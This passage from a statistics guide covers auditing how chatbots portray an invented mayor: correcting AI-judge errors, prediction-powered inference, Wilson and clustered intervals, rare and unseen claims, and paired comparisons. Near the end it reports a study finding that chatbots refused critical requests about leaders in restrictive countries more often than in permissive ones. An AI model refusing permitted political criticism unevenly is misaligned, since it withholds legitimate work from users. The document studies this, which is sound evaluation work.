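The raw figure was nearly right for the inquiry because the misses and false alarms almost cancelled out, but they don't for a rare claim. If a claim appears in 0.5% of answers, the same judge flags it in 5.4%. Out of 10,000 answers, it finds 45 of the 50 real mentions and adds about 498 false ones, so more than nine in ten of its hits are wrong. The formula can still recover 0.5%, but only if the auditor knows the specificity almost exactly. If the auditor assumed a specificity of 95% and it was really 94%, the corrected estimate would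 be 1.7%.

Researchers estimate the two rates from human-coded examples, usually with considerable uncertainty. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made the same point. On 164 pairs that people had also judged, GPT-5.4 recognised 61 of the 70 that people had judged similar and wrongly matched 3 of the other 94. Three errors in 94 are compatible with a false-alarm rate from about 1% to 9%.

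The margin of error has to include this uncertainty. With 400 answers, the observed share for Ellison has a standard error of 2.1 points. Dividing by 0.85 raises this to 2.5 points. If the two rates are estimated from 100 human-coded answers with the claim and 100 without, the standard error rises to 3.3 points.

The correction becomes unstable when the denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is close to zero, meaning the judge hardly does better than guessing. It can also fail when the judge's error rates were measured on answers that it marks more or less accurately than the ones being corrected. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had a judge mark two models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge's raw marks put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with one shared set of error rates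 widened that false gap to 33 points. The judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's, so error rates that fitted Qwen's answers were wrong for Gemma's. A judge that often misses hedged mentions could distort a comparison between two chatbots in the same way if one of them hedges more.

### Combining machine coding with human coding

*Prediction-powered inference* avoids the assumption that error rates carry over from one set of answers to another. A model codes a large number of answers, N. People code a smaller random sample of n answers from the same source, and the model codes these as well:

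estimate = average machine code over N answers + average of (human code − machine code) over n answers

Suppose a model codes 4,000 answers about Ellison and marks the claim as present in 23.7% of them. People and the model both code another 400. The model misses the claim in 9 of these and wrongly marks it as present in 16, so the correction is (9 − 16)/400, or −1.75 percentage points, and the corrected estimate is 21.95%.

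The estimate is unbiased however bad the model is, because the average difference between the human and machine codes estimates exactly the model's bias. A poor judge only makes the interval wider:

variance = variance of (human code − machine code) / n + variance of machine code / N

For Ellison the standard error is 1.4 points, which gives a 95% interval from 19.2% to 24.7%. The 400 human codes alone would have a standard error of 2.1 points, and people would have to code about 850 answers to match the combined estimate. (These figures assume one answer per prompt. Repeats and shared wordings would form clusters, as before.)

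The human-coded sample has to be random. If people check only the answers in which the model found the claim, they will catch its false positives but none of the claims it missed. If the auditor oversampled questions about controversies, both averages need weights, and *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) gives a version of the estimator that includes these weights.

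The method got its name from *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), which notes that survey statisticians already called its estimator for an average the *difference estimator*. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, traces that estimator to the 1970s and warns against using one pooled correction to compare two subjects. If the auditor pools the human-coded answers about two mayors and applies the same correction to both estimates, the correction cancels out when the auditor subtracts one from the other, leaving the judge's raw difference with all its bias. More human coding won't help unless each mayor gets a separate correction.

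Correcting each comparison separately becomes expensive when an audit has dozens of them. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata, 2026) addresses this problem using the 2024 election answers that Cen and colleagues had collected. It tests whether a user's stated race or party changed the substance of the answers. Each of its 72 comparisons covered one model and two versions of the same 186 questions, such as one with "I am a Democrat" and one without. In each comparison, five people rated 40 pairs of answers for similarity in facts, tone and framing, for a total of about 14,400 ratings across all comparisons. GPT-5-mini also rated the answers.

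Forty pairs give only a rough correction, so Emmenegger and colleagues used the other 71 comparisons to learn how GPT-5-mini's scores related to people's, and adjusted its scores to match. They then corrected each comparison with its own 40 human-rated pairs, so a poor adjustment could widen an interval but would not bias the estimate. The intervals were narrower than those from ordinary prediction-powered inference, especially when few human ratings were available.

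Nobody knows the true similarity of all 186 pairs, so the researchers couldn't check how often these intervals contained the true value. Instead, they tested the method by treating one model's scores as the truth. In this test, a popular refinement that uses the human-coded sample to decide how much to rely on the machine produced intervals that were too narrow with so few labels. They therefore left it out of the analysis of human ratings.

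### How much the choice of judge matters

An auditor who skips the human sample depends entirely on the judge. Messing measured the consequences on AILuminate, a safety test in which judges decide whether a chatbot's response is unsafe on subjects such as self-harm or violent crime. Three judge models coded 141 responses from four chatbots.

| Source of variance in the average score | Share |
|---|---|
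| Some judges are stricter than others overall | 43.8% |
| Responses differ within a hazard category | 20.8% |
| Judges disagree about particular responses | 16.7% |
| Judges react differently to the wording of their instructions | 12.4% |
| Wording of the instructions, averaged over judges | Under 0.5% |

The three terms that involve judges add up to 73%. Coding more responses wouldn't reduce the 43.8%, because a strict judge codes every response strictly. Three judges are too few to estimate precisely how much judges in general differ, but the judge-related share stayed between 68% and 83% when Messing left out any one of them.

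More data can make results from a single judge more misleading, because the intervals shrink around that judge's results. Messing's simulated audits used data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbots' responses. With 2,000 matches, 95% intervals based on one judge and one wording contained the average over all judges and wordings only 78% of the time. Averaging over several judges helps, but it can't remove a mistake they all make.

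Graders sometimes disagree because their instructions are unclear. In an appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude*, Claude and GPT-5 graded whether models treated opposing political requests even-handedly, on a sample of 250 prompts. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair in which one response merely noted that the issue was complex, while Claude marked such pairs down. The two graders' results differed most for Llama 4. In Tai and Li's terms, a codebook that specified whether an empty but polite response counts as equal treatment might remove much of this difference.

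The choice of judge can also change a study's conclusion. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, repeated 37 coding tasks from published social science with 18 models and several versions of the instructions, then used the codes to test 2,361 hypotheses. They counted a conclusion as wrong if it differed from the one that human codes supported. This happened for about 31% of hypotheses with the best models and half with the smallest. Most of these errors were failures to detect a real difference.

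A dishonest researcher could do much worse by picking a convenient model and wording. This could reverse the direction of 68.3% of the real differences and produce a "significant" difference in 94.4% of the cases where none existed. Newer models probably make fewer coding errors, but the risk was highest for results near the threshold of significance, where a few miscoded answers can change the conclusion. Auditors can guard against this by fixing the judge, its instructions and the codebook before they see any results, and by reporting every combination they tried.

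Baumann and colleagues also found that 100 human codes alone produced false positives about 10% of the time, compared with 30% to 40% when researchers combined human and machine codes without a correction. Corrections related to prediction-powered inference reduced false positives to the intended level but increased the rate of missed differences by up to 60 percentage points, so a valid interval can still be too wide to answer the question.

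### When human coders disagree

Emmenegger and colleagues use human ratings as the reference, even though people also disagree about answers, because those ratings define what the study measures. They accept that individual ratings contain noise. On this view, Ellison's 22% is the share of answers in which people applying the codebook would find the inquiry. Researchers can use human codes to determine whether a machine reproduces that figure and how far off it is.

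How much the disagreement matters depends on its cause. Random slips average out over more coders and more answers, but shared mistakes don't. If every coder overlooked one mention in 20, prediction-powered inference would produce estimates centered on 20.9% instead of 22%, and its interval wouldn't reflect the error. High agreement doesn't rule this out, because coders who trained together may all follow the same mistaken convention. High agreement doesn't make machine coding safe either, since Baumann and colleagues found no correlation between how well people agreed on a task and how often machine codes led to wrong conclusions.

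Human codes also can't show whether the codebook defines the right thing. Coders may all agree that an answer mentions an inquiry without knowing whether the inquiry took place, or whether "any official inquiry" is a better category than "any doubt about her ethics".

Stance is harder to code, because disagreement may reflect coders' own politics. In the invented answer, the statement that the board took no action is coded "favourable". Ellison's supporters would probably agree, but an opponent might think the board had let her off. Adding more coders wouldn't solve this, because the average would depend on how many supporters and opponents the auditor recruited. It is better to recruit both and report their results separately. If both groups find the chatbot harsher on Ellison than on the other mayor, the comparison doesn't depend on which side did the coding. If only her supporters do,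 readers need to see both figures.

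## Computing margins of error, and handling rare or unseen claims

The margin of error used so far, 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, works well for a claim that appears in 88 of 400 separate answers. Statisticians call the resulting range a *normal interval* because it treats the estimates as if they followed the bell-shaped normal distribution. This interval works badly for rare claims. Suppose Ellison's auditor asks 50 different questions once each, and three of the answers say Ellison once threatened to resign. The estimate is 6%, with a standard error of 3.4 points, so the normal interval runs from −0.6% to 12.6%, although a prevalence can't be negative.

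If no answer contains the claim, the standard error is zero and the normal interval shrinks to a single point at 0%. A claim with a true prevalence of 1% will be missing from a sample of 50 answers 61% of the time, so its "95%" normal interval excludes the true value more often than not.

### Wilson intervals for separate answers

The *Wilson interval*, published in 1927, fixes both problems. It contains every candidate prevalence that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed share, where the standard error comes from the candidate instead of the sample. If the true prevalence were 16.2%, the standard error for 50 answers would be 5.2 points, and the observed 6% would lie exactly 1.96 standard errors below it. If it were 2.1%, the standard error would be only 2.0 points, and 6% would lie 1.96 standard errors above it. The Wilson interval therefore runs from 2.1% to 16.2%. For x hits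 in n answers, the formula is:

(x + 1.92) / (n + 3.84) ± 1.96 × √(x(n − x)/n + 0.96) / (n + 3.84)

The Wilson interval is centred on the share that the auditor would get after adding about two hits and two misses to the data. This adjustment hardly matters in a large sample. For 88 hits in 400 answers, the Wilson interval is 18.2% to 26.3% and the normal interval is 17.9% to 26.1%.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested several methods on simulated results whose true rates they knew. With 100 questions, 95% normal intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, averaged over true rates spread evenly from 0 to 1. Wilson intervals performed well even in much smaller samples. So did a Bayesian method that starts by treating every rate as equally likely, which gives an interval of 2.2% to 16.2% for three hits in 50. Bowyer and colleagues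 chose not to name a sample size above which the normal interval is safe, because that size depends on the data. An auditor has little reason to look for such a threshold, since the Wilson interval is just as easy to compute.

The Wilson interval assumes that answers are independent, so it isn't valid when they share a prompt, a topic or a user. It also can't be applied directly to a weighted estimate.

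### Clustered standard errors

Miller brought *clustered standard errors*, which social scientists already used, into model evaluation. The auditor subtracts the overall prevalence from each answer's score of 0 or 1, adds up these deviations within each cluster, and squares each total:

clustered standard error = √(sum of the squared cluster totals) / n

Suppose 40 prompts are each asked ten times, and the claim about the ethics inquiry appears in 22% of the answers. A prompt whose ten answers all mention the inquiry has a total deviation of 10 × 0.78, or 7.8, which adds about 61 to the sum of squares. Ten mentions from ten different prompts, each asked once, would add only about 6. With Ellison's claim rates, the result is typically close to the 4.8 points calculated earlier for this plan.

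Miller found that clustering raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points on MGSM, a maths test that repeats each question in several languages, but only from 0.46 to 0.51 on RACE-H, a reading test with about three questions per passage.

Clustered standard errors need many clusters, because the formula uses the sampled prompts to estimate how much prompts vary. With only a handful of prompts, it usually underestimates that variation. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, normal intervals with clustered standard errors still contained the true rate too rarely in small samples. Only a Bayesian model that gave each cluster its own success rate performed well at every sample size.

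*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) tests a simpler remedy, which adapts the Wilson interval in two steps. The auditor first divides the number of answers by the design effect, which leaves an effective number of 76 for Ellison's 40 prompts. The auditor then multiplies this number by (1.96/t)², where t is the value that corresponds to 1.96 in Student's t distribution, a wider version of the normal curve for small samples. The degrees of freedom for t are one fewer than the number of clusters. For 40 prompts, this second step lowers the 76 to 71 and gives an interval from 14% to 33%. For ten prompts, it would reduce the effective number by a quarter.

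Anglin simulated 20 people who each contributed about 30 texts. An interval closely related to the Wilson interval contained the true rate 93.0% of the time after the first step alone and 94.7% of the time after both steps.

### Bootstrapping whole prompts or users

Some quantities have no convenient formula for the standard error. Examples are the inquiry's share of all the claims about Ellison, or a weighted prevalence corrected for the judge's mistakes. A *bootstrap* estimates their uncertainty by resampling the data:

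1. Draw 40 prompts at random from the 40 in the audit, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep all ten answers to every prompt drawn, and calculate the estimate.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times and sort the results. The middle 95% form the interval.

The auditor has to resample the units that the audit drew at random. If the audit sampled users, the auditor resamples whole users instead of prompts. If all the users got the same questions, resampling only users measures the uncertainty for those questions. To draw a conclusion about questions in general, the auditor has to resample the questions too. In a stratified audit, the auditor resamples prompts separately within each stratum, such as biography, policy or controversies, and keeps the number from each stratum fixed. D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) follow the same principle in *Computer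 Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, which tests AI agents that operate phone apps. They resample the tasks within each app but never the apps themselves, because they chose the apps deliberately.

Resampling answers only within each prompt would leave out variation between prompts. Developers don't always state which method they used to compute their published error bars. Arawjo (2026), in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, notes that Anthropic labelled some bars as computed by "bootstrap sampling within problems" without giving a confidence level. Many other developers draw bars that extend one standard error each way, which gives about 68% confidence, but readers tend to treat these ranges as near certain.

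Like clustered standard errors, the bootstrap fails when there are few clusters. Qiu measured how often nominal 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true score.

| Test | Clusters in the sample | Intervals containing the true score |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 50 templates | 97% |
| Maths problems | 20 templates | 93% |
| Maths problems | 10 templates | 85% |
| Programming tasks | 8 repositories | 91% |
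| Programming tasks | 4 repositories | 82% |
| Programming tasks | 2 repositories | 53% |
| Programming tasks | 1 repository | 0% |

With only one cluster, every resample is identical, so the interval has zero width. An auditor who can run only a few prompts can take the intraclass correlation from a pilot or an earlier audit and multiply the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. This restored the coverage of Qiu's intervals to between 93% and 98%, but coverage was as low as 76% for a score that counted a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded. An audit that measures whether a claim appears at least once in a batch of answers may have the same problem.

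The bootstrap also fails when a claim is so rare that the sample contains no hits, because every resample then has none either and the interval is again a single point at zero. Simulations in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) suggest that intervals from a whole-cluster bootstrap may be too narrow for rates below roughly 10%. As a remedy, Anglin adds an invented person with one success and one failure before resampling. Even with this addition, whole-cluster intervals for 20 people with about 30 texts each contained the true rate only 91.7% of the time. Resampling the texts within each person as well raised this to 94.7%, but made the intervals too wide when people had only about three texts each.

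### What it means to find nothing

If a claim has prevalence p, the chance that n independent answers all lack it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the highest prevalence still plausible at 95% confidence. The result is very close to 3/n, so statisticians call it the *rule of three*. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to safety tests and credits it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

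If the judge finds the claim in none of 400 independent answers, the claim's prevalence is probably below about 0.75%. If the judge finds only 90% of real mentions, that bound rises to 0.83%.

The bound is much weaker if the 400 answers came from 40 prompts. Suppose one prompt in 20 always produces the claim and the others never do, giving a prevalence of 5%. A random sample of 40 prompts has a 13% chance of including none that produce the claim, and repeating each prompt ten times would not help. The auditor has made only 40 independent attempts to find such a prompt, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/40, or about 7.5%, on the share of prompts that readily produce the claim. Here "readily" means often enough that ten answers would almost certainly reveal it. A prompt that produces the claim in 30% of answers qualifies, since ten answers would include it at least once 97% of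 the time.

Dividing 400 by a design effect of 5.3 would give a bound of about 4%, but the design effect for the inquiry may not apply to a different claim, and a sample with no hits can't be used to estimate a new one. Kaur also regards using an effective sample size in such formulas as a rough approximation. Without an estimate of the clustering from other data, 7.5% is the safer bound.

The share of prompts that produce a harmful response is easy to confuse with the share of responses that are harmful. According to Kaur, Anthropic reported that four of 328 prompts led Claude 2 to produce a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The testers had sampled five responses per prompt. This puts the share of such prompts between 0.3% and 3.1%, but users read responses, and the report doesn't give the number of harmful ones. Each of the four prompts could have produced between one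 and five, so between 0.24% and 1.2% of the sampled responses were harmful.

Finding nothing is also weaker evidence about very rare claims than about fairly rare ones. In Kaur's calculations, no hits in 520 independent trials are about 14 times as likely at a true rate of 0.5% as at 1%, but only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%, so the result hardly helps to choose between the two lower rates.

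### How many answers it takes to find a rare claim

An auditor can use the same formula to plan a search. If each answer has probability p of containing a claim, the auditor needs ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p) independent answers, rounded up, to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

| Prevalence | Answers needed for a 95% chance of a hit | Chance of a hit in 400 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | Almost 100% |
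| 1% | 299 | 98% |
| 0.5% | 598 | 87% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 33% |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 4% |

Finding a claim takes fewer answers than measuring how common it is. If a claim appears in 0.5% of answers, a sample of 598 would contain it about three times on average, and the Wilson interval for three hits runs from 0.2% to 1.5%. When a claim is this rare, most of the judge's hits may be false alarms, so a person should read every hit.

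### Claims that no answer has made yet

An auditor can search for the ethics inquiry because it is already on the list of claims. The model may also make claims about Ellison that nobody has thought to look for and that don't appear in the sample. Biologists have a similar problem with species. *Estimating the number of unseen species* (Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu, 2016) recounts how the naturalist Alexander Corbet spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya in the early 1940s. He caught 118 species once, 74 twice and 44 three times, and asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species he would find in another two years.

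The simplest estimate is of the chance that the next mention will be of a claim not yet seen in the sample. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) defines the *Good–Turing estimator* of this chance as the fraction of the sample made up of items that appear exactly once. Suppose Ellison's auditor has coded 2,000 claim mentions, and 60 of them are of claims that appear only once. The estimate is 60/2,000, so there is about a 3% chance that the next mention will be of a claim new to the auditor.

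This works because any of the 2,000 mentions could have come last. A mention that came last would be new to the auditor only if its claim appeared nowhere among the other 1,999. That is true of 60 of the 2,000 mentions, so the next mention should be new about 3% of the time.

The *Good–Toulmin estimator* looks further ahead. If the auditor collects t times as many further mentions as there are already, the expected number of new claims is:

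t × f₁ − t² × f₂ + t³ × f₃ − …

Here f₁ is the number of claims seen once, f₂ the number seen twice, and so on. For another two years of collecting Corbet's butterflies, t is 1 and the sum is 118 − 74 + 44 − …, or 75 new species. If 25 of the claims about Ellison appeared exactly twice, another 200 mentions (t = 0.1) would add about six new claims. When t is above 1, its powers grow so fast that small chance variations in the counts dominate the result. Orlitsky and colleagues show how to smooth the formula to extend its range, but they also prove that the range in which any method can be reliable grows only logarithmically with the sample size.

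The number of claims that the model could make is a different quantity. Eriksson (2026), in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, illustrates the distinction with the number of bugs in a piece of software and the number that users will run into in a given period. In 1984 the statistician Anne Chao published a formula that estimates a minimum for the number of unseen items:

unseen claims ≥ f₁² / (2 × f₂) = 60² / (2 × 25) = 72

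The formula assumes that each claim turns up at its own steady rate. If λ is the average number of mentions of a claim in a sample this large, the expected numbers of claims seen zero, one and two times are Σe^(−λ), Σλe^(−λ) and Σλ²e^(−λ)/2, where each sum is over all claims. The square of the second sum can't exceed twice the product of the first and third (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), and rearranging this gives Chao's minimum. The true number of unseen claims equals the minimum when all claims are equally common, and is higher when some are much rarer than others. The 72 is an estimate, with a standard error of about 25.

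The two results are consistent. If 72 unseen claims share 3% of all mentions, each accounts for about 0.04% on average, so the auditor would need thousands more mentions to find most of them.

These estimates require independent mentions, but claims in chatbot answers come in groups. A chatbot that says where Ellison went to school will probably also say what she studied. Asking the same question repeatedly causes a larger error. If one unusual question prompts the chatbot to say that she grew up on a farm, asking it ten times may produce that claim ten times. The claim is then not counted among those seen only once, even though only one question produced it, so the estimate of what new questions would add is too low.

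Eriksson treats each day's catch of butterflies as one observation, because butterflies caught on the same day tend to come from the same places. An auditor can likewise count prompts instead of mentions. Suppose the 2,000 mentions came from 40 prompts, and 120 claims each appeared in the answers to only one prompt. Another prompt would then add about 120/40, or three, new claims. The Good–Turing estimate from mentions would predict only 1.5, because a prompt's answers contain 50 mentions on average and the estimate expects 3% of them to be new claims. Eriksson shows that the Good–Toulmin estimator still works for grouped data, up to about a doubling of the sample, without any assumption about how the items in a group are related. The groups must be limited in size, however, because if all the unseen animals lived in one cave, an expedition would find all of them or none, and no formula could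 predict which.

Coding errors also affect the counts. If the auditor mistakes ten paraphrases of listed claims for new claims, the number of one-offs rises from 60 to 70, and Chao's minimum rises from 72 to 98.

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, repeatedly asked language models to list 20 mathematical theorems, then applied a smoothed estimator to the answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo named 868 genuine theorems and GPT-4o named 702, but the estimated totals, which include theorems not yet named, put GPT-4o ahead by 1,189 to 1,064. These estimates extrapolate to 100 times as many answers, far beyond the range in which the theory offers a useful guarantee. Theorems in the same list probably aren't independent either, since a model asked for 20 tends to avoid repeats. The study also discarded theorems that couldn't be verified. An audit of portrayal should skip this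 step, because false claims are part of what it measures.

### A rare claim that could do serious harm

Suppose the chatbot falsely says that Ellison was convicted of bribery in 2 of 1,000 answers to separate questions. Those two answers would lower an average accuracy score by 0.2 points at most, and a list of the most common claims about her wouldn't include the conviction. Yet if people ask 50,000 questions about her each month, a prevalence of 0.2% means that about 100 of the answers will contain the false claim.

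The overall prevalence of a false claim can also be low even when people who ask a particular question often receive it. If "Has Mara Ellison ever been arrested?" made up 1% of all questions, 20% of the answers to it included a false claim that she had been convicted, and no other question produced that claim, the overall prevalence would be only 0.2%.

The auditor should therefore report such a claim separately, next to the average. Deciding beforehand which kinds of claim count as serious, such as accusations of crime, prevents the auditor from choosing them to suit the results. For the invented conviction, the report could say:

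> Two of the chatbot's 1,000 answers (0.2%, 95% interval 0.05% to 0.73%) contained the false claim that Ellison had been convicted of bribery. At 50,000 questions a month, this would be about 30 to 360 answers with the claim. We repeated one of the two prompts 100 times, and 18 of the new answers contained the claim (95% interval 12% to 27%).

The repeats show that the original answer wasn't a fluke. But the auditor chose the prompt because it had produced the claim, so the repeats shouldn't count toward the overall prevalence, and the original hit shouldn't count among the 18. The report should also give the exact wording of the prompt and answer, the date and the settings, so that the company can investigate.

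*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) uses a related measure: how many answers a model generates to a given prompt before the first unsafe one. If 18% of answers contained a false accusation, the first would come after five or six answers on average. For some prompts the rate of unsafe answers may be as low as one in a million, so ten answers per prompt would almost never include one.

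An auditor who finds no serious false claims should still report the number of answers and prompts, along with the upper bound they support. Such details are often missing. In a preliminary review of nine public documents about leading AI models, Kaur found only one harm measure with exact counts of both harmful cases and trials.

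## Comparing subjects, models and dates

Ellison might accept that the chatbot mentions the ethics inquiry in 22% of its answers but still want to know whether it treats other mayors the same way. Suppose another invented mayor, from a neighbouring city, faced a similar inquiry, which the chatbot mentions in 17% of 400 answers about that mayor. The auditor has to work out whether chance could explain the 5-point gap, and then what the gap means.

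### Asking the same questions about both mayors

If the auditor drew a separate random sample of questions for each mayor, the variance of the gap would be the sum of the two variances:

standard error = √(0.22 × 0.78/400 + 0.17 × 0.83/400) = 2.8 points

The gap is 1.8 standard errors, and its 95% interval runs from −0.5 to 10.5 points. The result is inconclusive.

In a *paired design*, the auditor asks the same 400 questions about both mayors, changing only the name and the city, and analyses the difference between the two answers to each question. The variance then has an extra term:

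variance of the gap = (s₁² + s₂² − 2 × r × s₁ × s₂)/n

Here s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the yes-or-no codes for the two mayors, and r is the correlation between their codes for the same question. The correlation is usually positive, because answers about scandals tend to mention the inquiry into whichever mayor is named, while answers about housing tend not to. With a correlation of 0.4, the standard error falls to 2.2 points and the interval runs from 0.7 to 9.3 points, so the gap is significant at the 5% level. Two separate samples would need about 665 questions each to be as precise.

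These counts would produce that correlation:

| | Mentions the other mayor's inquiry | Does not mention it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions Ellison's inquiry | 40 | 48 | 88 |
| Does not mention it | 28 | 284 | 312 |
| Total | 68 | 332 | 400 |

The chatbot did the same for both mayors on 324 questions, so the evidence for a gap comes from the other 76, which split 48 to 28. If the chatbot treated the mayors alike, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3% of the time.

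Pairing reduces the standard error only to the extent that the answers are correlated. If the correlation were 0.1, the standard error would be 2.7 points and the gap would again be inconclusive.

An auditor can also calculate in advance how small a gap the audit can reliably detect. *Power* is the chance that an audit detects a true difference of a given size. For 80% power at the 5% significance level, the true gap must be about 2.8 standard errors. This *minimum detectable difference* is 6.1 points for the paired audit and 7.8 for the unpaired one. The paired audit would therefore miss a true gap of 5 points more than a third of the time. Detecting a 5-point gap with 80% power would take about 590 shared questions, or 980 separate questions for each mayor.

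Asking the same questions about both mayors also changes what the audit estimates. It excludes questions that make sense for only one mayor, such as why Ellison extended the tram line, and uses the same mix of topics for both. If people ask about one mayor's scandals more often than the other's, the gap in what voters read will differ from the paired gap.

### Overlapping intervals are not a test

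The separate 95% intervals for the two mayors overlap (18% to 26% and 14% to 21%), but the gap between the mayors is significant in the paired analysis. Even without pairing, overlap is a poor guide to significance. If two independent estimates have equal standard errors, their 95% intervals overlap until the estimates are 3.9 standard errors apart, but a gap of 2.8 standard errors is enough to be significant.

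Sielinski compares two websites by checking whether their intervals overlap. In 200 answers about running gear from OpenAI's SearchGPT, tomsguide.com received 9.5% of the citations (interval 5.5% to 12.5%) and runnersworld.com received 6.0% (interval 4.0% to 8.0%). The paper incorrectly states that the second interval lies entirely inside the first (4.0% is below 5.5%), and concludes that the result is statistically indistinguishable from a tie.

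A test of the difference is also inconclusive. Dividing each interval's width by 3.92 gives standard errors of about 1.8 and 1.0 points. If the two estimates were independent, the standard error of the difference would be √(1.8² + 1.0²), or about 2.1 points. The 3.5-point gap would then be 1.7 standard errors, with an interval from about −0.5 to 7.5 points. But both shares come from the same answers, so they may be positively or negatively correlated. A better method is to resample whole answers, as in an ordinary bootstrap, and recompute the difference each time.

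A difference can be real even when a single sample is inconclusive. Sielinski also sent the 200 queries to SearchGPT 25 times in about four hours, and tomsguide.com remained the most cited site, with a share between about 9.4% and 12.5%, so its lead was real for those queries on that day. The single sample leaves more doubt about whether the site would also lead on other questions about running gear, which repeating the same queries can't settle.

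### The noise floor and the smallest detectable gap

In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) applied paired comparison to medical advice. They gave models the same case under eight patient identities, covering four races and both sexes, and compared the answers for each identity with those for a White man. Some prompts stated the patient's race and sex, while others only suggested them through a name. The smaller of their two studies used four open models and six cases. The larger collected 58,080 answers from 24 configurations of 17 models and added 50 cases written by clinicians.

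Their noise floor was the share of answers that changed when they sent the same prompt again with a new *seed*, the number that sets a model's random draws. One model in the smaller study, Ministral 3, changed its pain rating 35% of the time. If an auditor switched the patient's race and 35% of that model's ratings changed, that would be no evidence that race affected the ratings. In the larger study, switching the identity changed answers a median of only about half a percentage point more often than repeating the prompt did, across models and measures.

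The study also shows how the choice of unit affects the minimum detectable difference. For recommendations of a strong opioid in the smaller study, the minimum was 4 to 14 percentage points when calculated from individual pairs of answers. But those pairs came from only six cases, and when Young and Matthews treated the case as the unit, they couldn't rule out differences of about 20 points.

Failing to detect a gap is weaker than showing that any gap is small. To show that gaps were small, Young and Matthews set a margin in each direction and checked whether the 90% interval lay entirely inside it. All the differences in pain ratings were within one point on a 0-to-10 scale. On the clinicians' cases, 9 of the 238 differences in how often models offered an opioid failed the test with a margin of 10 percentage points. With 400 shared questions, an auditor could not show that the chatbot treats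 the two mayors equally to within 3 points, because the 90% interval would extend 3.6 points each way even if the observed gap were zero.

Testing many gaps also produces false alarms. If an auditor tests 20 unrelated claims and the chatbot treats the mayors alike on all of them, there is a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) that at least one gap will pass the 5% test. The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. For 20 tests the threshold becomes 0.25%, which the Ellison gap would not meet. Young and Matthews made 1,386 comparisons, of which 25 passed the 5% test and none passed after a correction for the whole study. Six passed after a milder correction within a single model's results, and all six showed a higher pain rating or more frequent opioid offers for Black patients. An auditor who names the ethics inquiry as the main claim before collecting any data can test it at 5% and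 treat the other claims as exploratory.

A comparison between groups may depend on which name represents the reference group. Google's Gemma 3 seemed to rate every other group's pain slightly higher than White men's when the prompt gave only a name. Nearly all of this difference came from one of the two names used for White men. The other groups' ratings averaged 0.13 points above those for "Greg Baker" but only 0.01 above those for "Todd Walsh". Young and Matthews did not formally test the difference between the two names, but if they had used only one name per group, they might have reported the effect of a single name as a racial difference.

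### Claims about groups

A single neighbouring mayor could be as unusual as Greg Baker. The problem is worse if the auditor wants to say something about a group, for instance that the chatbot is harsher on women who are mayors than on men. Suppose the claim rate varies between mayors of the same sex with a standard deviation of 10 points. With five women and five men, the standard error of the gap between the groups is at least:

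10 × √(1/5 + 1/5) = 6.3 points

More answers about the same ten mayors can't reduce this. With so few mayors, the observed gap would have to be at least about 15 points to be significant. With 50 women and 50 men, the standard error could fall to 2 points.

The mayor is therefore the *unit of analysis*. The auditor averages all the answers about each mayor into one number and compares the two sets of numbers. Elbouanani and colleagues had 1.9 billion data points in their audit, enough to make even trivial gaps statistically significant, so they averaged the scores for each subject before testing. This left them with 984 politicians, 228 countries and 1,200 companies.

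The models in that audit classified sentences such as one reporting that a politician had undisclosed business ties. Only the name changed, and the sentence contained enough evidence for the correct label, so the name should have made no difference. The researchers scored each name by how many standard deviations it moved the model's judgement from the average for all names. Politicians from the centre to the left averaged 0.040, and those on the right and far right averaged −0.052.

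Even after averaging by politician, scores may still cluster by party if a model treats members of the same party similarly. The 269 politicians on the right and far right came from about 80 parties, so the test probably overstates the precision somewhat. Groups compared on one trait can also differ on others. Women scored 0.075 and men −0.019, but only 17% of the women were on the right or far right, compared with 30% of the men. By a rough calculation, this political difference accounts for about 0.01 of the 0.09 gap in scores.

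### Which leaders do chatbots criticise?

In July 2026, Euronews' *AI chatbots more likely to criticise Western leaders than authoritarian ones* (2026) reported a comparison between much smaller groups. The underlying study is *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) by the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions.

The researchers compared five places that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) with five that have no such laws or rarely enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). They gave ten models seven requests about each of four targets in each place (a named leader, a high office, an institution and the government in general), and sent each request five times. They sent the requests in English through the API from Australia and obtained 13,524 answers.

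| Request | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Write a critical flyer or limerick | 14% | 34% |
| Give a yes-or-no opinion | 41% | 41% |
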